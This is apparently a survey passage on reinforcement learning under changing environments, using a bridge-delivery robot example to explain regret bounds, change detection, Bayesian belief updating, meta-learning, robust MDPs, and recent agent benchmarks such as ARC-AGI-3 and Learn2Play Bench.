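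1. Divide the T steps into batches of B steps. At the start of each batch, choose one action at random and make it better than the others by a small amount ε.
2. An agent needs roughly 1/ε² steps to distinguish such a gap from noise. If ε = 1/√B, the batch ends before the agent can reliably find the better action.
3. The agent therefore loses an amount of order ε per step, or εT = T/√B altogether.
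4. Each new batch uses about ε of the budget. There are T/B batches, so they use about εT/B = T/B^(3/2). Setting this equal to V gives B = (T/V)^(2/3).
5. Substituting this B into T/√B gives a loss of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Besbes and colleagues also constructed a policy that comes close to this limit when V is known. In a stationary environment, known methods achieve a regret of order √T. For a million steps, √T is 1,000, while V^(1/3) T^(2/3) with V = 1 is 10,000. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how regret grows rather than its exact size.

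The average loss per step is of order (V/T)^(1/3). If V stays at 1, this falls from 0.1 after 1,000 steps to 0.01 after a million, so the agent benefits from running longer. But if the environment keeps changing at the same pace, V grows in proportion to T. With V = T/1,000, the loss stays near 0.1 per step however long the agent runs. The batches in the proof are then 100 steps long, and nothing the agent learned before the current batch is useful, so a robot that has made a million trips has no advantage over one that has made a few hundred.

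This conclusion depends on how the proof constructs the task. The better action in each batch is independent of all earlier ones, so experience from earlier batches doesn't help the agent choose. Recent experience is still useful within each batch, but in this worst case an ever longer record adds no benefit. If the same spring floods return every year, the budget also grows with time, but an agent that recognises the floods can use what it learned the year before.

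### Adapting without knowing how much will change

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that sliding windows, discounting and periodic restarts can all achieve the best possible growth rate for a given variation budget. These methods do less well when there are only a few sudden changes. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) points out that with L stable periods in T steps, the best achievable regret is of order √(LT), while fixed windows, fixed discounts and fixed restart schedules can do no better than L^(1/3) T^(2/3). For ten stable periods in a million steps, that is about 3,200 compared with 21,500, again ignoring constants. A window short enough to adapt soon after a change discards useful data during long stable periods.

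Wei and Luo's own method, MASTER, is meant to work without knowing L or V. It takes an ordinary learning algorithm for stationary environments and runs several copies of it:

1. MASTER divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the last. One copy of the algorithm covers the whole block. MASTER also schedules fresh copies at random for shorter periods of many different lengths.
2. At each step, the agent follows the copy with the shortest period and pauses the others.
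3. Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available, which in a stationary environment should not be too low.
4. If a copy earns clearly more than an earlier optimistic estimate, some option must have improved. If the average reward falls clearly below the estimates, something has got worse. In either case, MASTER discards everything and starts again.

The fresh copies solve the problem of the repaired bridge. The old copy rarely tries the bridge because it has a long record of closures, but a new copy has no such record and has to test the bridge. Copies that run briefly detect large changes quickly, and those that run longer can detect smaller changes. Wei and Luo prove that for bandits and many other tasks, MASTER's regret grows at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, whether the changes are few and sudden or many and small.

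#### A guarantee that starts too late

Those omitted factors matter a great deal in practice. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that neither of MASTER's tests can detect a change unless the task lasts at least 1.24 billion steps. A robot that made one delivery a minute would need more than 2,300 years to take that many steps. For the simplest bandit, with two actions and Wei and Luo's own settings, the minimum is 143 billion steps. The guarantee on MASTER's regret is also uninformative for tasks of up to 400 trillion steps, because the bound is at least as high as the regret of an agent that loses the maximum reward at every step.

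Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of a bandit with five actions and up to 100,000 steps. MASTER did not detect any changes, and its results resembled those of an agent that restarted at random with 5% probability at each step.

Methods with a statistical change detector did consistently better. These detectors extend the idea behind CUSUM to cases where the engineer does not know the rates before and after the change. With ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size, the detectors reported between eight and nine on average. They missed more changes when the changed action was only slightly better than the others, and one method reported about one in ten. With over 3,000 changes, or one every 32 steps, the detectors reported only about 100, because there was too little data between changes. Even so, their regret was lower than MASTER's.

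GLRklUCB, an established method, forces the agent to try every action regularly so that it can detect when one has improved. Surprisingly, two variants without forced trials often did even better. Their learning algorithms already try uncertain actions from time to time, which was apparently enough in these tests. With more actions, or an action that looks very bad, occasional trials might not be enough.

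*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach into a general method that adds a change detector to any bandit algorithm that performs near-optimally in a stationary environment. *DARLING* (2026) extends detection to reinforcement learning more broadly. For tasks of realistic length, engineers therefore have good reason to prefer an explicit detector to MASTER, even though MASTER was the first method to offer such general guarantees.

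### Updating the old solution or starting again

Once a robot knows that the bridge has closed, it has to revise its plans. If it plans with a model, the closure may affect only one entry in that model. We might hope that the robot could then repair its old plan with little computation.

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, studied how much computation such a repair takes after the smallest possible change, which moves probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. The algorithm has to keep an approximately correct estimate of the starting state's value. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, they proved that each update takes an average of almost S × A × H operations in the worst case, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps,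 that is about a billion operations per change, nearly as much work as solving the whole task again.

A version of the delivery problem shows where the difficulty comes from. The robot chooses one of a million districts, and a dispatcher then sends it to a random address there. The robot is paid only for deliveries to addresses on today's list, so it should choose the district with the largest share of its addresses on the list. A slight change to the list may make a different district the best, and the robot may have to search nearly all of them to find it. Papadimitriou and Peng showed that a much faster way to update the answer would also solve a search problem that is hard if SETH is true.

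SETH concerns logic puzzles in which one has to set n variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and under SETH no method can remain substantially faster than this as the conditions are allowed to involve more variables. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a weaker claim which SETH implies, so SETH was refuted too. OpenAI's proof passed a computer check in the proof language Lean, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) explains that many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed one of the two hypotheses and so lost their support.

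Papadimitriou and Peng's lower bound assumes SETH. Their proof is still correct, but because SETH is false, it no longer gives a reason to think that updates must be slow. A fast method may still not exist, since the proof shows only that such a method would refute SETH, and refuting SETH does not by itself provide one. The search problem in the proof could also turn out to be hard for some other reason, which would give the bound new support.

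#### Adding an action

The positive result does not depend on SETH. If the only change is that new actions become available, an update takes on average on the order of H⁵/ε³ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps and ε is the acceptable error. With ten steps and an error of 1, that is about 100,000 operations. Apart from the logarithmic factors, this number does not grow with the number of states.

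A new option can never make a state worse, because the agent can ignore it, so values only go up. The algorithm passes an increase on to other states only if it exceeds ε/(4H). Since no value can rise above H, this happens at most 4H²/ε times for each state. The argument fails when an old action gets worse, because values can then fall as well as rise. Updating a plan when a tunnel opens therefore takes little computation, but the result doesn't guarantee this when a bridge closes. Papadimitriou and Peng also gave a lower bound for keeping the solution almost exact while adding actions, but that bound relied on SETH and is no longer supported either.

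#### What to keep after a restart

Papadimitriou and Peng suggested exploring further after each change and restarting when the extra exploration stops helping. Gerogiannis and colleagues cited this work as one reason to focus on methods that restart. That reason is now weaker, but change detectors' success in simulations does not depend on it.

The theorem is also about computation, which is often easier to obtain than experience. A robot can recompute its plan overnight without making any new trips. But if it deletes its records of the long road because the bridge has closed, it has to make more deliveries to relearn what those records contained. Resetting a neural network while keeping its stored data relies on the same distinction, since the network can be retrained without collecting that data again.

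Restarting is especially wasteful if old conditions return. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) describes an environment that alternates between two settings, A and B. An agent that restarts at every change has to relearn A from scratch each time it returns. The paper's method, Context Q-learning, keeps a separate table of values for each setting. When the agent detects a change, it switches to the next setting's table, so when A returns it improves its old solution instead of replacing it. The method assumes that the agent knows the order in which the settings occur. Without that knowledge, the agent can detect that A has ended but still has to work out what has replaced it.

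### Detecting changes that nobody foresaw

CUSUM tests for a change that someone has described in advance, such as a lower success rate. In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on changes that agents and their designers have not anticipated, called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). It asked teams to develop both software that generates new situations and agents that can recognise and respond to them (DARPA, 2019).

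Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an agent that starts with enough expertise to do well in a range of environments. A sudden, unannounced and lasting change then makes it perform worse. The agent must work out from limited experience when the change happened and how to revise its expertise to perform acceptably again. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle that enters a region with unfamiliar kelp, strong currents and distorted sonar.

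Langley argues that such an agent must be able to carry out its task, notice when observations differ from its expectations, find the likely cause, and repair the part of its knowledge that is wrong. If the vehicle keeps veering to the right, the cause could be a cross current or a bent propeller, and each calls for a different correction to the agent's knowledge. He rejects relearning everything from scratch, because most of the old knowledge is still correct and the vehicle may not survive long enough to relearn it.

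SAIL-ON distinguished nine types of novelty, including new classes of objects, changed attributes, and changes in how objects interact or in what the agent can do. One of its test domains was the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) explains that the evaluators kept the changes secret. Agents had to signal when they were confident that something had changed, and the evaluators compared the agents' win rates before and after the change.

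*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports detailed results for one agent, which played 100 games against three standard opponents in each trial. The evaluators introduced a change in one game and kept it for the remaining games.

| Type of change | Changes detected | Games won | Games won by the best competing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
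| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Object classes, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| Object classes, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attributes, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attributes, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

Detecting a change was quite different from coping with it. The agent detected almost half of the hard changes to object classes but won only 29% of the games, not much more than the 25% that each of four equal players would average. It missed two thirds of the hard changes to representation, yet won more often than in the normal game. Some changes may need no response, or may even make the game easier.

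Another Monopoly agent, in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), detected 73.8% of the hidden changes without any false alarms. Its win rate did not always fall in the games where it missed a change, so a low detection rate can understate an agent's performance. The tests were also easier than ordinary use, because the teams knew that the rules or the board might change and designed their agents accordingly.

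SAIL-ON also supported work with Science Birds, a research version of the game Angry Birds in which testers can alter the objects and the physics. *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments* (Xue, 2024) describes a benchmark that combines eight novelties with five physical situations, such as rolling or falling objects. Each of the 40 kinds of task has a counterpart without the novelty, so testers can distinguish an agent that fails to adapt from one that could not do the task even without the novelty.

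Xue's method, NAPPING, discards very little. It keeps the trained policy, looks for groups of similar states in which that policy now fails, and changes the agent's actions only there. In Angry Birds and three simpler simulated tasks, agents adapted to a wide range of changes within a few episodes. But NAPPING can correct failures only after they occur. In a simulation, the agent can start a new episode after each failure, but a rescue drone might crash the first time its old policy fails.

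## Working out the new situation while acting in it

An agent can sometimes avoid failing in a new situation by learning more about it before committing to an action, though getting the information may carry a penalty. Suppose the delivery robot can detour to a viewpoint and see whether the bridge is open, but the detour subtracts 1 from its reward. As before, crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, and the long road is worth 6.

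### When it pays to look first

Let p be the robot's probability that the bridge is open. If the robot looks and finds the bridge open, it crosses and ends up with 9. If it finds the bridge closed, it takes the road and ends up with 5. On average, looking first is worth

9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 4p

| p | Cross at once | Long road | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
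| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 8.6 |

Looking first is better than taking the road when 5 + 4p > 6, or p > 0.25. It is better than crossing at once when 5 + 4p > 10p, or p below about 0.83. At p = 0.7, a robot that considers only the two routes will cross and earn 7 on average, while one that looks first will earn 7.8.

The old record still matters because it sets p. After 100 open trips, Laplace's rule puts p at about 0.99, and the robot would give up 1 point for a look that almost never changes its route. In a city where it knows nothing about the bridge, p might be 0.5, and looking is the best choice by 1 point.

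### Updating the belief

Some evidence costs nothing. Suppose cars from the bridge pass the depot while the robot is loading. If the bridge is open, the robot sees at least one car 80% of the time, and if it is closed, only 5% of the time. Bayes' rule gives each possible situation a new probability in proportion to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observation in that situation. If the robot starts from p = 0.7 and sees no car, the new value is

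0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.33

Looking is still slightly better than the road, at 6.3 against 6. If the robot sees a car, p rises to 0.97 and it should cross without looking.

When the situation can change, the robot also has to adjust its belief for the time that has passed. Take the bridge that closes whenever it rains upstream, where each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9. If p was the probability for yesterday, the probability for today, before any new evidence, is

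0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The day after the robot sees the bridge open, p is 0.9 and the robot should cross. If it makes no delivery that day, p falls to 0.82 the next day, and looking becomes slightly better. The day after the robot sees the bridge closed, p is 0.1, then climbs to 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30 over the next three days. A robot that considers one delivery at a time should therefore take the road for three days and look again on the fourth. The robot needs no separate rule for discarding old data, because each observation loses influence at the rate the weather changes.

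### Planning ahead with a belief

What the robot learns on one trip can help on later ones. Suppose the bridge is either open or closed for the next ten trips, and the robot does not know which. It has three sensible plans:

- Always taking the road brings 60.
- Looking once and then using the right route brings 59 + 40p on average.
- Crossing at once and then using the right route brings 54 + 46p on average.

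Looking is now better than taking the road whenever p is above 0.025, compared with 0.25 for a single trip. The upper limit is still 0.83, because trying to cross also reveals whether the bridge is open.

The general method, known as the Bayes-adaptive formulation, treats the belief as part of the state. If b is the agent's belief about the hidden context and b′ is the updated belief after the next observation, then

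V(s, b) = max over actions a of the expected value of r + γV(s′, b′)

The expectation averages over the possible contexts, weighted by b. An action that brings no reward can still be best if it leads to a more useful belief, so the agent needs no separate instruction to explore. The epistemic POMDP applies the same idea to whatever an agent's training left undetermined.

Exact planning of this kind quickly becomes impossible. With 20 bridges, each open or closed, there are more than a million contexts, and a belief assigns a probability to each one.

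Working out the best policy for each context and averaging these policies according to the belief can give a poor result. Run and Ding use a formula of this form to summarise many systems. At p = 0.7, the robot would cross 70% of the time and take the road 30% of the time, for an average of 6.7, which is worse than always crossing. As with the robot that had to choose between two bridges, combining the policies for each case leaves out the best choice, which here is to look first. An agent that learns only by imitating well-informed experts could also fail to learn to look first.

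### Training a network to adapt

A network can learn to approximate the calculation through meta-reinforcement learning, that is, by training on many related tasks. An early method from 2016 has the name RL², or "RL squared", because reinforcement learning produces a network that itself does something like reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a task at random, such as a simulated city whose bridge is open or closed.
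2. The network acts in this city for several episodes. It receives its last action and reward along with each observation, and it keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that it passes from one step to the next, even between episodes.
3. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all these episodes.
4. The program clears the hidden state and draws another task.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the hidden state serves as a belief about the current environment. Because step 3 counts the reward from all the episodes, the network can learn to take a detour in the first episode when the extra reward later makes up for it.

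VariBAD, from 2020, makes the belief more explicit. Part of the network learns, by predicting rewards and transitions, to turn the history so far into a probability distribution over hidden contexts. The policy takes that distribution and the current state as input.

In-context reinforcement learning is a more recent version of the idea. A sequence model, often a transformer like those behind language models, takes its record of observations, actions and rewards as input and adapts its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Here "context" means this record, not the hidden context of the environment. In algorithm distillation, for example, a model trains on the full learning histories of another algorithm, from unskilled to skilled behaviour, and so learns to imitate how that algorithm improves. Run and Ding also include language-model agents if feedback from their actions changes their later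 decisions, which excludes a chatbot that only remembers a user's name.

Run and Ding propose a simple check for whether a model really adapts, which is to give it the same observation with two different histories and compare its actions. A robot at the depot should behave differently after five closures than after five open trips. The history with better evidence about the present situation should also lead to more reward, since a large difference in behaviour is not enough.

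### When the situation changes partway through

Once the environment can change, a record may help or harm, and its age does not settle which. Run and Ding define the value of a record as the difference it makes to the agent's expected reward:

value of a record = expected reward with the record − expected reward without it

Suppose a note that the bridge is open makes the robot head for the bridge when it would otherwise have taken the road. If the bridge has closed, the robot gets 0 instead of 6, so the note's value is −6. When the bridge reopens, its value is +4.

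No fixed history length suits sudden, gradual and recurring changes alike. Run and Ding therefore want every claim about an agent's memory to pass two tests, one where the agent should discard old records and one where it should recover them. If entirely new situations keep appearing, the agent also needs to explore and to estimate its own uncertainty.

Sometimes the evidence fits several explanations. If a delivery fails, the bridge may have closed, or the robot may have a damaged wheel that would stop it on the road too. An agent that settles on one explanation too early will interpret all later evidence in terms of that explanation. Feedback can also arrive late. If the robot learns only at the end of the week which deliveries arrived, it will keep acting on its old belief for days.

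Average reward can hide how an agent handles a new situation, so Run and Ding also recommend measuring recovery time. This is how long an agent takes after a change to reach a chosen fraction of the best possible performance. They add that an average over many runs may not describe any single run well. An agent that has bad luck early on carries a misleading history into every later decision, and its owner experiences only that one run.

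### The limit that training sets

The variety of its training tasks limits how far an agent of this kind can adapt, except where its network happens to generalise beyond them. This is because, under Bayes' rule, a situation that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

Suppose the robot trained in a thousand simulated cities, and in each one the bridge stayed either open or closed for the whole session. After crossing the bridge once, the robot could be certain it would stay open, and training never rewarded it for doubting this later. If a real bridge is open in the morning and closes at noon, the robot sees something that was impossible in all thousand cities. The updated probabilities are then undefined, because Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The network will still produce an action, but its training did not prepare it to choose a sensible one.

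Run and Ding therefore warn against blaming such a failure on the model's size. The model may have been trained only on tasks in which old records stayed correct, or the program that selects its history may have supplied the wrong part. They also note that theoretical guarantees for in-context learning usually assume a coherent history from a stable family of tasks.

A designer could add cities in which the bridge closes at noon, but would first have to think of that possibility. Lehman and colleagues raise this objection to meta-learning. Large language models have trained on so much text that their range of "tasks" is hard to state, so researchers have started to invent new games to test them.

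### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC puzzle tests, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions at each step. Nobody tells it what the cells represent, what the actions do or what counts as winning, so it has to explore, build a model of the game, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

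The ARC-AGI-3 score measures how much experience an agent needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, and an agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. People can solve all the games, but not every person solved every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

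Verified scores rose very quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores are ARC Prize's, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup. The setup is probably the adapted one, because the page lists the adapted score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

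#### What the two setups change

A model has the same weights in both setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses memory features that the model's developer built for it. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

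An agent's record of its moves contains much of the evidence for its beliefs, but if the agent loses the beliefs themselves, it has to infer them again each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an example. In the official July setup, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest messages disappeared as well. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

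GPT-6 Astra also did better in the adapted setup, scoring between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the fuller history probably helps too.

Which setup is fair depends on the question. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize told OpenAI that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that models can compete on equal terms. OpenAI argues that its products use these settings. The adapted score, which includes them, is the better measure of how well a deployed agent can learn a new environment, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

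#### How the models solve the games

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that the strongest models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Their methods look much like explicit belief updating. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes to track objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test that let it run code, it played a maze game with guards and patrols. It wrote one program to find its way, then added others for combat and the patrols' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what it then saw.

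Zeng and colleagues built this routine into a system called Schema, in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against the history of play and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13% in the official setup. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99%, though the system replayed low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result. Models therefore already had, by July 2026, much of the ability that first appeared in official scores in September.

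The skill is far from universal. In ARC Prize's list of results, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, scores 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from November, scores 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles come with worked examples, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Learning by acting seems to be a separate ability from spotting a pattern in examples someone else chose, although the choice of setup may explain part of the gap.

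The games are also easier to learn from than most real environments. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and closed-ended, so one clear observation can permanently rule out a hypothesis. A robot beside a bridge that opens at random, by contrast, needs many trips to tell whether it opens 90% or 50% of the time. A perfect score is only weak evidence that an agent could cope if the rules changed halfway through a game.

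### Learn2Play Bench

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent cannot complete a level with a partly successful plan, but in many real tasks a mediocre plan earns some reward every time, and the agent has to decide whether to look for a better one. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision with 20 new text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion, while hard work does not. The agent plays each game five or ten times and can use what it learned earlier.

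The agents do learn. Claude Opus 5's scores rose by 21 points out of 100 between the early and late attempts when it ran in OpenCode, an open-source program for running coding agents. In a simpler setup that discarded all records between attempts, the same model's scores fell by 5 points. The software around the model again made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's average best score was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

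Li and colleagues also recruited students, 21 to 30 for each game, to play under the same rules.

| Player | Average best score | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Top three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |

The best people reached higher peaks than any agent, but the comparison favours the people because Li and colleagues picked the top player out of more than 20 for each game, whereas they averaged each agent's peaks over three runs. The average participant did far worse than the leading agents.

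#### Reusing a plan that half works

People varied their play from one attempt to the next more than agents did. Action sequences in consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 for the top three people and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). This second difference could easily be due to chance because there were so few human cases. Both comparisons cover only the ten games that stay the same between attempts, and only agents that use Claude Opus 5.

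An agent can stop exploring too soon, as happened in GemForge, a game in which players combine gems to make more valuable ones. After a failed combination, Claude Opus 5 noted that it should never combine third-tier gems, treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, although 791 were possible. In another run, a program that rewrites the agent's instructions recorded one failure, jade with opal, and then banned whole classes of combinations that the agent had never tried.

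An agent using Bayes' rule would have been much less confident. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that no combination works and that one in four does. A single failure raises the probability that none works from 50% to 57%. The agent would need about ten failures in a row to reach 95%.

Repeating a reliable plan is not always a mistake, however. The best human players had lower averages over all attempts than the leading agents, so varying their plans may have lowered their scores on some attempts. They had a reason to accept this, because Li and colleagues paid a bonus for the highest scores. People also stop exploring. In a game about predicting the outputs of an unknown machine, one of the two best human players tried 17 test inputs in the first attempt, 40 in the second and none in the remaining three. A successful agent went on to write a program that checked whether its explanation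 was the only one that fitted the data.

#### Knowing why an action worked

In the other ten games, the rules stay the same between attempts but the characters, menus or layouts change, so players have to separate the rules from the details of one attempt. In Poisoner, they choose dishes for a king with hidden tastes. GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, concluded that sourness made no difference, ruled out temperature in the same way, and then tested saltiness.

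To measure the effect of these changes, Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved when the same version of a game repeated and when a new version appeared each time. In OpenCode, Claude Opus 5 gained 4.1 points per attempt with repeated versions and 3.5 with new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 with repeated versions but only 2.2 with new ones. In the game about office promotion, Opus 5 applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to each new boss. Sonnet 5 started over with each boss, testing that boss's preferences.

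A correct belief does not guarantee a good plan. In Haunted Inn, where certain guests must not stay in certain rooms or next to each other, Opus 5 stated the relevant rules and then gave each guest the first safe room. That left no safe room for the last guest. On its next attempt, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options.

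## Acting when the situation cannot be identified: robust policies, caution and asking for help

An agent sometimes has to act before it can find out which situation it is in. In a new city, the delivery robot may have no sensible value for p, the probability that the bridge is open. This is a mild form of Knightian uncertainty. The robot can still choose an action that does tolerably well whether the bridge is open or closed, refuse to act, or ask someone who knows.

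### Planning for the worst case

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities in an ordinary MDP with a whole range of plausible ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the modern version to two papers from 2005. The agent has to solve

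max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π when the transition probabilities are P. The uncertainty set U contains every P that the designer considers plausible. The inner minimum gives a policy's reward under the worst P in U, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which this worst-case reward is highest. Researchers often describe this as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the most harmful P in U and cannot change it afterwards.

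In the bridge example, the set contains two environments. The robot can cross at once, take the long road, or first detour to the viewpoint, which subtracts 1 from its reward.

| Action | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Long road | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Look first | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The long road has the best worst result, so a robust robot takes it. The last column uses a different standard, minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the best reward available in an environment and the reward the robot gets there. If the bridge is open, the robot could have earned 10, so taking the road has a regret of 4. If it is closed, the robot could have earned 6, so trying to cross has a regret of 6. Looking first has a regret of 1 in both cases, so a robot that minimises its largest regret will look first.

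An agent that plans for the worst case can still learn. Grand-Clément gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions every second step. One action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which, though this never changes. In the worst case, a policy that ignores its history can do no better than toss a coin every time, which gives an expected total reward of 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin once, sees the result and then sticks to the good action averages 4.29, whichever action is rewarded.

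### Choosing the set

Engineers can build the uncertainty set from the agent's record by including all probabilities within a certain distance of the observed frequencies, with a smaller distance where there are more observations. Suppose there is no viewpoint, so the robot can only cross the bridge or take the road. If the bridge was open on 90 trips out of 100, a standard 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.824 to 0.951. Crossing is then worth at least 8.24, so even a robust robot crosses. If the bridge was open on 9 trips out of 10, the interval starts at 0.555, so crossing could be worth as little as 5.55, and the robot takes the road.

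Grand-Clément shows that the policy is at least as likely to earn its worst-case reward over the set, or more, as the set is to contain the true probabilities. This result assumes that the true probabilities stay constant. If they change without the agent noticing, the set may contain only values close to the old ones, and a longer record makes this worse because it shrinks the set.

A designer who distrusts the record can add the closed bridge to the set by hand, but the robot will then always take the road. If the bridge is open 99% of the time, this wastes 3.9 per trip on average. Adding more dangers can make the rule useless. Suppose the robot can use the viewpoint again, but a flood could block the road as well, so either route might bring 0. Crossing and taking the road now have the same worst result. The worst result of looking first is lower, at −1, because the robot may make the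 detour and then find both routes blocked. But looking first still has a largest regret of only 1, so minimax regret works better with this larger set.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Without the viewpoint, the robot takes the road, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 6 for crossing. It would reject an express crossing worth 15 if the bridge is open and −20 if it is closed, because that option's largest regret is 26. But adding the express crossing raises the best reward available on an open bridge to 15. This increases the road's largest regret to 9 and leaves that of the ordinary crossing at 6, so the robot now chooses the ordinary crossing.

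Some of the excess caution comes from an assumption made to keep the problem solvable. For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even computing the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, which means that the worst case for each state, or for each state and action, can occur independently of the others. Suppose a route worth 10 crosses two bridges, repairs on either would subtract 3, and the city has only one repair crew. The true worst case is 7, which is better than the road. Under rectangularity, both bridges can be under repair at once, so the worst case becomes 4 and the robot takes the road. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the strictest version of the assumption can give overly conservative policies, and describes weaker versions that have been proposed.

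### Training across many simulations

Robot builders more often use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training. The robot may be heavier in one session, the floor more slippery in another, and the motors slower to respond in a third. Standard training then optimises the policy's average performance over these variations rather than its worst-case performance, so the result depends on how often each variation occurs as well as on which ones the designer includes.

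The method's best-known early success came in 2019, when OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, and the hand then turned a real one. The method is now routine. *Push the Limit* (2026) trained a full-size humanoid robot to sprint and to take corners at speed. Its simulator changed a mass by up to 5 kilograms in either direction, made the ground rough, wavy or sloping, and suddenly pushed the robot every 5 to 10 seconds.

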